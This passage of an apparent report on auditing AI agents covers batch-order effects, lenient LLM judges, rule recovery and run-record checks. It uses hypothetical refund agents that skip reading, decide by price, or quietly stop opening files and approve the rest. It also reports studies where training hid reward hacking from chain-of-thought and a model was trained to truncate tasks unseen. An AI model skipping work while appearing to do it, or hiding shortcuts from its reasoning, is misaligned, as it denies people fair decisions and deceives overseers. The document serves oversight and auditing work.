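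| Task and models | Decisions changed by a new random grouping |
|---|---|
| Harm and grading, five models with 4–9 billion parameters | 11–22% |
| Harm and grading, four models with 14–32 billion parameters | 6–15% |
| Star ratings, the five smaller models | 2.9–3.9% |

Some of these decisions would have changed even without regrouping, so Xie and Alanwar also kept the batches fixed and made trivial changes, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction. In the smaller models, regrouping changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more of the harm and grading decisions than the most disruptive trivial change did. In the larger models, the difference was 4.2 to 9.1 points.

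One student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which the human grader marked correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct when grading it alone. It then marked the answer partially correct in two random batches and correct in a third, with a probability of at least 0.85 every time. A model's confidence is thus a poor guide to whether its decision would change if the cases were regrouped.

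To find out what about the batch mattered, the researchers changed one part of the arrangement at a time. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on grading:

| What changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| The order of the batch, with the same neighbours | 12.0% |
| The neighbours, with the item in the same slot | 12.2% |
| Both, through a new random grouping | 13.5% |

Subtracting the first figure from the last leaves 1.5 points for membership (which items share the batch), and subtracting the second from the last leaves 1.3 points for the item's own slot. Most of the remainder comes from the order of the neighbours, which also changes whenever the neighbours do. Across the smaller models on harm and grading, order accounted for 62–80% of the flips, slot for 5–17% and membership for 0–14%. The rest came from slot and membership acting together, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish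 from zero.

Order can matter because a model writes its decisions one after another. By the twelfth item, it has read all 25 texts and written eleven decisions. Xie and Alanwar stopped the smaller models just before a decision and swapped in material from another batch. Replacing the model's earlier decisions changed 7–23% of the decisions that followed, and replacing the neighbours' texts changed 9–26%. Reordering the rest of the batch changed only 4% of decisions in the first slot, where the model has made no earlier decisions, compared with roughly 10–12% in the later slots they tested.

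This is interference between cases, which is different from a blanket rule. The smaller models' ratings tracked the human labels on harm and grading. Given one item that deserved a yes and one that didn't, they ranked the pair correctly 72–83% of the time, counting ties as half. Their decisions depended on the case and, improperly, on its neighbours. A's and B's decisions depend on neither the decisive facts nor the neighbours, so regrouping doesn't change them. An auditor who treated every change after regrouping as a sign of skipped judgment would wrongly flag the agents that read the requests.

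D and an honest reader suffering from interference can both fail a shuffle test. But D stops refusing at the same position in every order, while the honest reader keeps refusing bad requests throughout the folder.

Interference also affects the decisive edits. When eight edited copies share a run, each has seven altered neighbours, any of which could cause a flip. Mixing decisive and harmless edits in the same runs exposes both to this interference, so the net flip rate removes most of its effect.

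Xie and Alanwar's models wrote all 25 decisions in one reply. An agent that opens one file at a time might behave differently, although the earlier files and decisions usually remain in its context.

### Why accuracy and voting miss it

The five smaller models ranked harm and grading items about equally well whether they saw them singly or in batches. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking, and it changed by between −0.033 and +0.010. The batches would probably have passed a check on labelled data.

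With two possible decisions, simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in two runs and e₁₂ is the share of cases that both runs get wrong, then

flip rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

Suppose that C makes 20 mistakes in each of two runs, so its accuracy is 90% both times. If the mistakes are on the same 20 requests, no decision changes. If the second run's mistakes are on 20 different requests, 40 decisions change, or 20% of the folder.

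Borderline cases make the effect larger. Xie and Alanwar model each decision as a hidden score compared with a threshold, and let v be the share of the scores' variance that comes from the arrangement of the batch. When v is small and half the scores lie above the threshold,

flip rate ≈ √(2v) / π

A v of 1% changes about 4.5% of decisions. Averaging scores removes these flips slowly because their share scales roughly with the square root of v. Averaging over nine independent arrangements divides v by nine but the flips only by about three.

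Majority votes do worse than averages. Xie and Alanwar had the smaller models judge each batch in nine different orders and took the most common decision on each item. This took nine times as many model calls and still left 52–60% of the flips between two groupings, partly because reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it. They also tried voting over fifteen different batches. The majority still differed from the decision made when the item was judged alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases, compared with 10.9–19.8% for one batch, so most of the disagreement wasn't random.

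Voting would make D worse. If the retailer shuffled the folder nine times and took the majority decision, it would refuse a bad request only if D read that request in at least five of the nine orders. The chance of that is about 10%, so the retailer would refuse around 3 of the 30 bad requests, down from 9 in a single run.

### One case per call

When each case is judged in a separate call, the agent sees no neighbouring cases. D never gets past its first 60 requests when given one at a time, so it refuses all 30 bad ones. Compared with the batch, 21 decisions change from approval to refusal and none change the other way. The net shift, which is the difference between the number of changes in each direction, is 10.5% of the folder. A may start refusing too, but if it still applies its rule to a batch of one, this check can't detect the rule.

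A large net shift doesn't prove that an agent skipped cases, however. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models decide from titles and abstracts which of 6,642 papers belonged in five literature reviews. The models saw the papers one at a time and then in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of decisions for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3–14.0% for GPT-5-mini, depending on the review. A positive net shift means more inclusions in batches:

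| Papers that belonged in the review | Net shift, Llama-3.3-70B | Net shift, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.7 points |
| 3.5% | +4.3 points | +0.6 points |
| 10.5% | +3.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 17.4% | +10.5 points | +6.0 points |
| 53.0% | −25.3 points | −11.0 points |

Llama's shift in the fourth review is as large as D's. In the last review, 80 of its 300 decisions changed, and the figures imply that 78 of them went from inclusion to exclusion. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may pull the share of inclusions in each batch towards a moderate value. Such a bias would affect how many papers the model accepts, but it could still choose which ones to accept on their merits. The cause remains uncertain because only one of the reviews was balanced, and the study used one arrangement of the batches and one run per condition.

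Their results also show that a summary score can improve even when more decisions get worse than better. In the review where 3.5% of papers belonged in it, batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, but made 85 decisions worse and only 29 better. F2 rewards finding relevant papers more than it penalizes including irrelevant ones.

Gupta and Kamble (2026), in *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data*, found another effect of sharing a call in recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models estimated from browsing records how likely each shopper was to buy a given product or add it to the cart. For each of 1,000 products in an online shop's data, they judged 80 browsing sessions either in separate calls or all in one. The correlation among judgments about the same product was 0.011–0.021 in separate calls and 0.035–0.114 in a shared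 call. A single upward or downward shift common to the whole call accounted for 11% to 30% of the difference between the two methods, and it was unrelated to how often shoppers actually chose the product.

The effect was weaker on data from a second shop, where sharing a call raised the correlation for three of the five models. Gupta and Kamble ran each shared call once, so they can't say whether a rerun would produce the same shift.

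Shared shifts matter for an audit because the binomial calculations assume that decisions are independent. On that assumption, an agent that refuses 6.5% of requests almost never approves 140 in a row. But if its threshold shifts from batch to batch, so that it refuses 1% of requests in half of its batches and 12% in the other half, it still averages 6.5% and approves 140 in a row in about one batch in eight. The auditor therefore needs several runs before concluding that an honest agent could not have produced such a streak.

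Decisions made one at a time aren't always right either. In the same study, every model ranked 40 products better when it saw their summaries together, for every outcome and shop, possibly because the other products showed what was normal in that shop. Xie and Alanwar also found that when the majority decision from fifteen batches disagreed with the single-item decision, the majority matched the human label more often in four of ten combinations of model and task. Comparing cases should help less with the refund policy, which has fixed criteria, but the auditor still needs planted cases to tell which of two conflicting decisions is correct.

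### Can batching be safe if decisions change?

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* seems to contradict these findings. It reported stable accuracy for up to 100 tweets per prompt, with six of the eight models losing less than 2 points. Batches of that size cut token costs by over 80%, and several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately in larger batches. The paper concludes that batches of 25 to 100 tweets are safe for most current models.

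Both results can be true, because the tweet study measured accuracy, not how many labels changed. If a model makes a yes-or-no decision correctly 85% of the time alone and 84% of the time in batches, anywhere from 1% to 31% of its decisions could have changed. The study also kept the tweets in one shuffled order throughout, so it couldn't detect the effect of a different grouping. Case difficulty also matters. Xie and Alanwar's star ratings, where the right answer was usually clear, changed far less often than their grading decisions.

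Whether the changes matter depends on what the judgments are used for. A researcher estimating what share of tweets support a law may not mind them if the errors cancel out, but a customer who is denied a refund because of the other requests in the folder has more reason to object.

### Logically linked cases

The correct decisions on two requests can be linked even when nobody knows what either decision should be. One request is at least as strong as another if it has a receipt whenever the other does, its item was returned no later, and its item is faulty whenever the other's is. Under the retailer's policy, if the weaker request deserves approval, so does the stronger. An agent that approves the return of an undamaged kettle on day 29 must also approve an otherwise identical return on day 10.

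A folder of 200 requests already contains many such pairs, so a program can search the decisions from a single run for violations. The program must take the facts from the retailer's records, because an agent could misreport them in its written reasons.

B does badly on this check. It approves 24 bad requests because they are cheap and refuses 34 good ones because they are expensive, which gives 816 pairs of an approved bad request and a refused good one. Many of these pairs will be violations, but not all, since the bad request may have a fault that the good one lacks. C wrongly approves 3 requests and wrongly refuses 17, giving only 51 such pairs. D breaks the rule when it approves a hopeless request near the back after refusing a slightly better one near the front.

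A never breaks this link, because it approves both the stronger and the weaker request in every pair. A link can expose a constant rule only if it requires different decisions, as a decisive edit does. The auditor therefore again has to know which fact should change the decision.

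## Finding out what the agent read and which rule it followed

All the checks so far examine the agent's decisions. The run record shows what the agent did before deciding, and sometimes contains the blanket rule itself.

Suppose the retailer's folder holds the policy, 200 request files, and a spreadsheet that lists the order number, product and price of each request. Receipts, return dates and fault reports appear only in the request files. The four run records might look like this:

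| Agent | Requests opened | Decisions made after fetching the facts they needed | Seconds per request, first 60 / last 140 | How it entered its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | under 1 / under 1 | A script writes "approve" 200 times |
| B | 0 | 0 | under 1 / under 1 | A script tests the price column |
| C | 200 | 200 | 20 / 17 | One at a time |
| D | 60 | 60 | 20 / under 1 | One at a time up to request 60, then a loop |

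Agent A opens only a handful of files, such as the policy and the spreadsheet, and none of them is a request.

To measure the share of requests opened, the auditor should count a request only if its contents came back to the model. A command to open a file can fail, and some tools cut off long outputs. The auditor should also count files rather than commands, because one command can load fifty files. If a script searches all 200 files for the word "broken", the record shows 200 files opened, but the model has read none of them.

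The next column is stricter, and the facts it requires depend on the case. A refusal for lack of a receipt needs only the receipt check, so the agent can skip the photographs of the fault. Facts fetched after the agent enters its final decision don't count, since it could only have used them to justify that decision. D fetched nothing for its last 140 decisions, all of them approvals. A check of the decisions alone would find nothing wrong with 119 of these, because they were correct.

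The time an agent spends on each request and the amount it writes are weaker measures. Both drop sharply for D at request 61, but an honest agent may also write less once it has settled on a format, and timings are hard to interpret when an agent works on several files in parallel. A sudden drop is a good reason to check which files the agent opened around that point.

The record has to come from the software that runs the tools, because an agent can describe steps it never took. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on o3-mini that was asked a question about Formula 1 results. The agent skipped the race calendar, settled on the wrong race and pretended to run code that added up the points. The researchers had written a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the steps each task required, and scored agents by the share of steps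 completed, with extra weight for risky omissions. The o3-mini agent scored 25 out of 100 on this task.

But completing the steps doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On the same question, an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 and got the answer wrong, while one built on GPT-4.1 scored 84 and got it right. Across fifteen tasks from a public benchmark, the GPT-4.1-mini agent followed the required steps far more closely than the o3-mini agent, but it answered five correctly and the o3-mini agent answered six. So an auditor who finds that an agent opened every refund request still has to check its decisions.

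### When a script is legitimate

B's script is close to the clearest evidence an auditor could get, because it contains the rule. But agents also use scripts for good reasons. A script may enter 200 decisions that the agent reached by reading, or it may send each request to a language model along with the policy, in which case the auditor also needs the records of those calls.

Even a script that makes the decisions can be legitimate. If the spreadsheet had reliable columns for the receipt, the return date and the fault, a script could apply the retailer's policy directly:

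approve if receipt and (days ≤ 30 or faulty)

This isn't a blanket rule, because its decisions depend on the decisive facts. It would probably lead to fewer mistakes than C. The agent should still disclose it, since the retailer asked for individual assessment and may have wanted someone to notice things that aren't in the spreadsheet.

The same line of code is much harder to defend if "faulty" is a box that customers tick and the policy calls for checking their photographs. The script then decides based on the customer's claim instead of whether the product is faulty. Comments in the code are only the agent's description of what it does, so to judge a script, the auditor should trace where each input came from and then run the script on altered rows to see which inputs change its output.

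### How much of the record a checker needs

An auditor may want an LLM judge to read long records. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested how much of the record such a judge needs. The agents looked up lab results and placed orders in a simulated hospital records system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs, 137 from agents and 56 scripted, and made 416 copies with one fault each. The eight types of fault included an order for the wrong patient, a tenfold dose error, and a missing lab check. Six open-weight judges then assessed the correct and faulty runs separately.

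The main measure was net discrimination. If b₁₀ is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the correct run, and n the number of pairs, then

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

As with the net flip rate, a judge that gives every run the same verdict scores 0. These are the averages for the six judges when the instructions told them to check each step:

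| What the judge saw | Δ when the fault left the final answer unchanged | Δ when the fault changed it | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The −0.01 follows from the design, because when a fault doesn't change the final answer, a judge that sees only the answer receives the same input for both runs and can't do better than 0. The 0.00 beside it is more informative, because there the answers did differ, but the judges had nothing to compare them with. They still flagged more than half of the correct runs, so an auditor who counted only the faults caught might have wrongly concluded that the judges were good at detecting faults.

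Including the tool outputs had the largest effect on false alarms. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve results overall, and it lowered detection of misreported lab values by 0.18. An auditor should therefore give an LLM judge the tool outputs and be wary of adding the agent's reasoning.

In 38 of the faulty copies, Ghafouri deleted a lab check that had to come before an order. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38. A rule-based checker that went through the steps caught every one, and the judges caught about 95% when they saw the whole run. But the checker missed all 60 wrong medical codes and 70% of the faults in which a number kept its value but changed its unit. Across all faults, the checker caught 71%, a majority vote of the judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

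Because Ghafouri planted these faults, they show what a checker can catch but not how often agents skip steps. The unmodified runs give some idea of that. The step checker flagged 9 (1.5%) of the 587 that the benchmark grader accepted. In all nine, the agent correctly placed no order but never fetched the lab result needed to justify that decision. These runs resemble D's 119 correct approvals, but they don't show a blanket rule. Each run was a separate task, and the agent may have defaulted to not ordering or may have missed a step.

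Faults this rare also make a judge's warnings hard to use. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would point to a real fault. The study used short tasks in one simulated system, so its rates may not apply to a long batch.

### Opening a file does not prove that it mattered

An agent can fetch a fact and ignore it. In 60 of Ghafouri's faulty copies, the agent's action contradicted the lab result, for example by placing an order when the result showed that the patient didn't need one. Counting the files the agent opened would not have revealed the error, because none were missing. On average, the judges flagged 78% of these copies.

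Some of the judges also disregarded decisive facts they had noticed. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that wrongly called a run safe. In nine of them, the judge's explanation acknowledged that a value the agent reported contradicted the patient's record.

An unopened file is therefore much stronger evidence than an opened one. If the return date appears only in request 150 and the agent never opened that request, the date can't have affected the decision. If the agent did open it, the date could have affected the decision, but B could also open all 200 requests and then decide by price. To tell whether B did this, the auditor has to work out what rule would produce its decisions.

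### Recovering the rule

1. Make a table with one row per request. Record the agent's decision, the decisive facts, and every superficial feature the agent might have used, such as price, message length, keywords and position in the batch.
2. Set aside 60 requests at random.
3. Using the other 140, find the constant rule that best matches the agent's decisions, then the best one-feature rule, then a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions.
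4. Test how well each rule predicts the agent's decisions on the 60 requests set aside.
5. Keep the simplest rule that predicts about as well as the best one.
6. Check how well the same rule predicts the decisions of careful reviewers on the same requests.

Setting some requests aside guards against a chance match, since one feature in a table of thirty may well fit the 140 decisions. The comparison with reviewers is needed because a rule that predicts both the agent's and the reviewers' decisions may just be a good summary of the policy.

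The table below shows how often four rules would match each agent's decisions on all 200 requests, assuming that the reviewers apply the policy perfectly and that price is unrelated to merit.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Careful reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 80% | 78% | 95.5% | 85% |
| Approve if under $100 | 80% | 100% | 67% | 77% | 71% |
| The retailer's policy | 85% | 71% | 90% | 89.5% | 100% |
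| The policy up to request 60, then approve | 95.5% | 77% | 82% | 100% | 89.5% |

The price rule predicts all of B's decisions but only 71% of the reviewers'. The pattern to look for is a rule that uses none of the decisive facts and fits the agent far better than it fits people who read the requests. The policy itself is the best predictor for C. It predicts 90% of C's decisions, and the other 10% are C's mistakes.

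D shows why the auditor shouldn't rely on the plain percentages. "Approve everything" predicts 95.5% of D's decisions, more than the policy does, but none of its nine refusals, so its balanced accuracy is only 50%. Nine refusals are also too few for fitting a tree, since only about six would be among the 140 requests. If the run record shows that D stopped opening files at request 60, the auditor can write down the rule in the last row and test it directly instead of inferring it from the decisions.

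The biggest risk is a feature that merely correlates with the right answer. In the variant of the batch where 25 of the 30 bad requests are expensive, the price rule predicts 90% of the careful reviewers' decisions, although none of them looked at the price. It also predicts 82% of C's decisions, while "approve everything" predicts only 78%, so an auditor who hadn't recorded return dates might conclude that C was deciding by price.

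The auditor can tell which rule an agent followed by looking only at the requests on which the two candidate rules disagree. This variant has 20 such requests, of which 5 are cheap but deserve refusal and 15 are expensive but deserve approval. B follows the price on all 20, while C follows the policy on about 18. If a real batch has too few such requests, the auditor can plant some or edit the price and the return date separately.

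Recovering the rule also depends on the table having the right columns. If the auditor left out price, B's rule might look like a preference for certain products.

### Policy capturing

Psychologists have long used this method, known as policy capturing, to study expert judgment. It grew out of the lens model associated with Egon Brunswik, which represents a judgment J as a weighted sum of observable cues Cᵢ:

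J = β₀ + Σ βᵢCᵢ

Researchers estimate the weights βᵢ from a person's past decisions, then compare them with the weights that best predict the true outcomes or with another judge's weights. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) describes a 2003 study that compared guidelines for treating depression with the weights implied by doctors' prescriptions.

Weller and Barkett apply the method to language models and measure how closely a model's weights match an organisation's:

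cos θ = (β_org · β_LLM) / (‖β_org‖ ‖β_LLM‖)

The result is 1 when the weights are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. On the refunds, C should score close to 1 against the policy and B close to 0. A has no score, because all its weights are zero. Weller and Barkett had nearly the same problem. After they told Grok 4.1 Fast how its credit decisions differed from a bank's, including that it approved too few applicants, the share of applicants it rated good risks rose from 37.5% to 99.5%. They left this result out of the comparison because they could learn so little from it about the model's weights.

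It is also easy to read too much into a good fit in their credit data. Five models rated 600 applicants, each described by twenty cues. A simple weighted rule predicted the models' decisions with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94, but the best rule of the same type reached only 0.776 for the bank's decisions, so the models' decisions were more rule-like than the bank's. That doesn't mean the models used a blanket rule, because the fitted rules drew on all twenty cues, including legitimate ones such as credit history. The bank's decisions may also have been harder to predict because its staff knew things about the applicants that the cues left out.

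One of the five, DeepSeek-v3.2, rated only 5.5% of applicants good risks, while the bank had rated half of them good. Its decisions were still highly predictable from the cues (0.93), which fits a very strict threshold better than the near-constant rule suggested by the spread of its decisions alone. Its accuracy was only 52.5%, so its basis for rating applicants had little in common with the bank's. The study can't show whether that reflects an inability to judge credit risk or a different view of it.

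Human inconsistency also complicates the comparison. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that people often judge the same kind of case inconsistently, while language models tend to be more consistent. No rule can predict random variation, so an honest, consistent agent may look more rule-bound than the reviewers. Using the majority decision of several reviewers for each request would reduce this effect. The same paper notes that weighted sums tend to fit human judgments well even when people combine cues in more complicated ways. A recovered rule therefore summarizes what the agent does, but the agent may reach its decisions in another way.

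### Can the agent say which rule it used?

It would be easier to ask the agent which rule it followed. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested this approach in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* by comparing the reasons models gave with rules recovered from their choices. The models chose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For a drug, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on every attribute, so each choice involved a trade-off. The researchers fitted a weighted rule to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others.

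The fitted rules predicted 80.4% of the choices on the new problems. But when the models had to name the attribute that mattered most, their answer matched the one the rule identified only 61% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from close calls, where two attributes mattered about equally. In the quarter of cases with the smallest difference between the top two attributes, the model's answer disagreed with the rule 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the rule and the model's answer disagreed and removed the information about one attribute at a time to see which account was better. Removing the attribute identified by the rule changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%.

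For an auditor, a recovered rule is therefore better evidence than a stated reason, at least for the small and older models in the study. The study is weaker evidence about whether a model would admit to using a blanket rule, because these models were weighing several relevant attributes and had no reason to conceal how they chose. When the researchers replaced one attribute with an irrelevant one, such as the thickness of a label's border, the models almost never named it, and the fitted rules rarely picked it out either. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a model that decides based on an irrelevant feature will say so.

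*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the refund problem. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a written policy, a request, and three similar past cases with their recorded decisions. One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after about ten minutes, and the past cases were three weaker complaints. The model approved the guest's request in none of six runs when those complaints were labelled DENY, and in all six when they were labelled APPROVE. When it approved, it cited the relevant criterion by number and said the hot water was a "special amenity that does not function". It didn't mention the past decisions.

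Across 65 requests under nine policies, changing the labels on past decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised the model's approval rate by 39.1 points. Someone reading the model's reasons could have concluded that the policy had settled each request. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect by only about ten points. This was a strong bias rather than a blanket rule, because the researchers had chosen close calls and the facts of the past cases also affected the decisions. Two of the largest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no tendency to follow the labels. If a refund agent can see earlier decisions, those decisions belong in the table for rule recovery.

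### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions a shortcut. The task-gaming study used such passages to learn what DeepSeek v4 Pro expected its grader to check. But training can make a model stop mentioning shortcuts that it still takes.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that this happened at Google in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor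 who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the model was improving.

In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. It also concerned reward hacking in general, so it provides no direct evidence of blanket rules.

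Penalising only the final output may not avoid the problem. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, reports that when a model was penalised for mentioning a form of cheating in its output, the mentions also disappeared from its reasoning, though this was found only in toy environments. In two training runs by Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, models learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment despite instructions not to. In one run, the model's reasoning did not match its behaviour. Only that run had a penalty for drifting away from the model's original behaviour, but two runs are too few to establish the cause.

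If an agent writes "I'll approve the rest without opening them", that is important evidence, and the auditor can check it against the record of which files the agent opened. The absence of such a sentence is weak evidence that the agent read the requests, especially when nobody outside the company knows what the agent's training penalised.

### Confessions

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to stop early on lists of 8 to 14 simple items, such as support tickets to sort, whenever its instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. It typically completed 25–60% of the list. They also trained a control model that always finished. Because they had trained both models, they knew which one was lazy. Like D, the lazy model stopped partway, but it usually left the remaining items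 blank or handed them back, and only sometimes filled them with placeholders.

The researchers then tried to get both models to confess to sometimes stopping partway through a list. They asked each model why it did this and began its answer for it with words such as "Honestly, the real reason I truncate multi-item tasks is". They also had the models complete texts about an assistant with this habit, such as a bug report. The model that stops early and the one that finishes every list produced confessions at indistinguishable rates, so a confession obtained this way is not evidence that a model stops early.

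Kane and colleagues could tell the two models apart by training a small part of each on examples of unfinished lists, because the lazy model picked up the habit faster. But this requires access to the model's weights and a good guess about what to look for, and laziness was the hardest of their five behaviours to bring out.

Greenblatt's observation that agents usually admit to unfinished work when asked doesn't necessarily conflict with this result, because the questions were different. Greenblatt asked about a job the agent had just done, whose steps were still in its context, while Kane and colleagues asked about a general habit and included most of the answer in the question. Greenblatt's kind of question is more useful to an auditor, who can check the reply against the run record.

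For the refunds, the auditor could ask D which requests it never opened, or ask for the return date on request 150 without letting it open any more files. D can't know that date, but C should, unless the file has dropped out of its context. The auditor should also ask the same questions of an agent whose record shows that it opened everything, to find out how often an honest agent fails them.

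## Evidence from grading and judging

The closest published evidence about blanket rules comes from studies of LLM judges. Many of these judges are too generous, though a judge can be too generous without following a blanket rule. Published results are often detailed enough to exclude a blanket rule, but they seldom show whether the judge was lenient or unable to judge correctly.

In nearly all of the studies, the judge received one piece of work, or one pair to compare, at a time. The studies therefore can't reveal an agent like D, which stops reading partway through a batch, or one that grades a whole batch with a script.

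### Judges that accept almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus*, a National University of Singapore study, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 buggy programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Against those labels, most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

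A judge with exactly those two rates would look rather accurate. If 90% of the feedback were valid, its accuracy would be

0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.889

or 88.9%, slightly below the 90% for accepting everything unread. The table repeats the calculation for the judge that caught the most invalid feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for the team's remedy, a minority veto.

| | Valid accepted | Invalid caught | Accuracy if 90% is valid | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
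|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | – | – |
| Judge at 96% and 25% | 96% | 25% | 88.9% | 60.5% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 80.8% | 68.7% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Minority veto | 95.5% | 30.9% | 89.0% | 63.2% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

AICET's project page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything". That is a little too strong. A judge at 96% and 25% rejects invalid feedback about six times as often as valid feedback, so it isn't following a constant rule. Its c of 1.2 indicates a lenient threshold, but its d′ of 1.1 is far below the lenient refund agent's 2.3, so leniency is only part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro has practically the same d′, so under this model of judgment it rejected feedback more readily but was no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

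An auditor could test this by asking each judge for the probability that a piece of feedback is invalid. If the probabilities ranked the feedback well, moving the cutoff would fix most of the errors. Of the 453 invalid items in the labelled data, 91 referred to code that didn't exist in the student's program, and the other 362 made incorrect suggestions. A capable but lenient judge should catch a much larger share of the 91, because those errors are flagrant.

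The minority veto treats feedback as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. Jain and colleagues measured each method's error in estimating what share of a model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points and a simple majority by up to 14.8, while accepting all feedback would have been off by at most 13.5. The majority did badly partly because nearly a tenth of the verdicts were missing or malformed, and a missing verdict counted against the feedback. After the researchers repaired most of these, the majority was off by at most 4.8 points and the veto by at most 2.8. They used the human labels to choose the cutoff of four, so the 2.8 figure may understate the veto's error.

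The veto still misses 69% of the invalid feedback. It estimates the total well because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. With the average mix of valid and invalid feedback, it wrongly accepts about 5% of all feedback and wrongly rejects about 4%. Accurate totals may be enough for a developer choosing between models, but they do little for a student who receives bad advice.

The team's other remedy corrects the total directly. If a judge accepts a share P of the feedback, the valid share g is

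g = (P − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The formula divides by J, which is 0.21 at 96% and 25%, so a one-point error in P becomes an error of almost five points in g. For a judge with a constant rule, J is 0 and the formula is undefined. Jain and colleagues cut the largest error to 1.2 points by fitting all 14 judges together and using human labels for five of the models.

Newer models than those in that study are still lenient. In *NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces a Brazilian dataset for testing search systems, every LLM annotator used the label "irrelevant" less often than any human annotator did. DeepSeek-3.2 was the least lenient, but a more lenient model's labels often produced a ranking of search systems closer to the human-based one. This suggests that lenient models don't always discriminate poorly.

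The wording of the task can also change the threshold. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) had nine models from 2023 and 2024 label passages returned by search systems. Human assessors had judged 33% of the passages relevant. GPT-4 labelled 53% relevant when the prompt asked only for a label and 31% when it asked for an explanation first. The reported figures imply that, with the longer prompt, GPT-4 correctly rejected more of the irrelevant passages (about 85%, up from 65%) but accepted fewer of the relevant ones (about 63%, down from 90%). Its ability to tell the two apart barely changed (d′ fell from about 1.6 to 1.4), so the prompt mostly moved the threshold.

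### Strict judges and what calibration reveals

A strict threshold can produce long runs of failures just as a lenient one can produce long runs of passes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) registered the hypotheses and main analyses in advance, then had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below.

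Yet the two models ranked the essays about equally well. Each of the 12 judges' scores correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so no judge gave every essay the same score.

With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under human marking but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human marks to estimate how strict the model was, and shifted its other scores by that amount. Wrong failures fell to 10% of all essays, while 16% now wrongly passed.

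Shifting a judge's scores upward helps test whether it is applying a constant rule. If the judge gives every essay the same score, either all of them cross the pass mark or none do, whereas if it is merely strict, some cross and others stay below. Strictness explains most of the essays Nova Lite wrongly failed, but not the 26% of decisions that remained wrong after the shift. Some of those may be due to errors in the human marks, which came from essay-correction websites and had no second rating to check them against.

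Strictness can also change when a provider updates a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An auditor who compares an agent's refusals across several weeks therefore needs to know that the model stayed the same.

### Scores that bunch together

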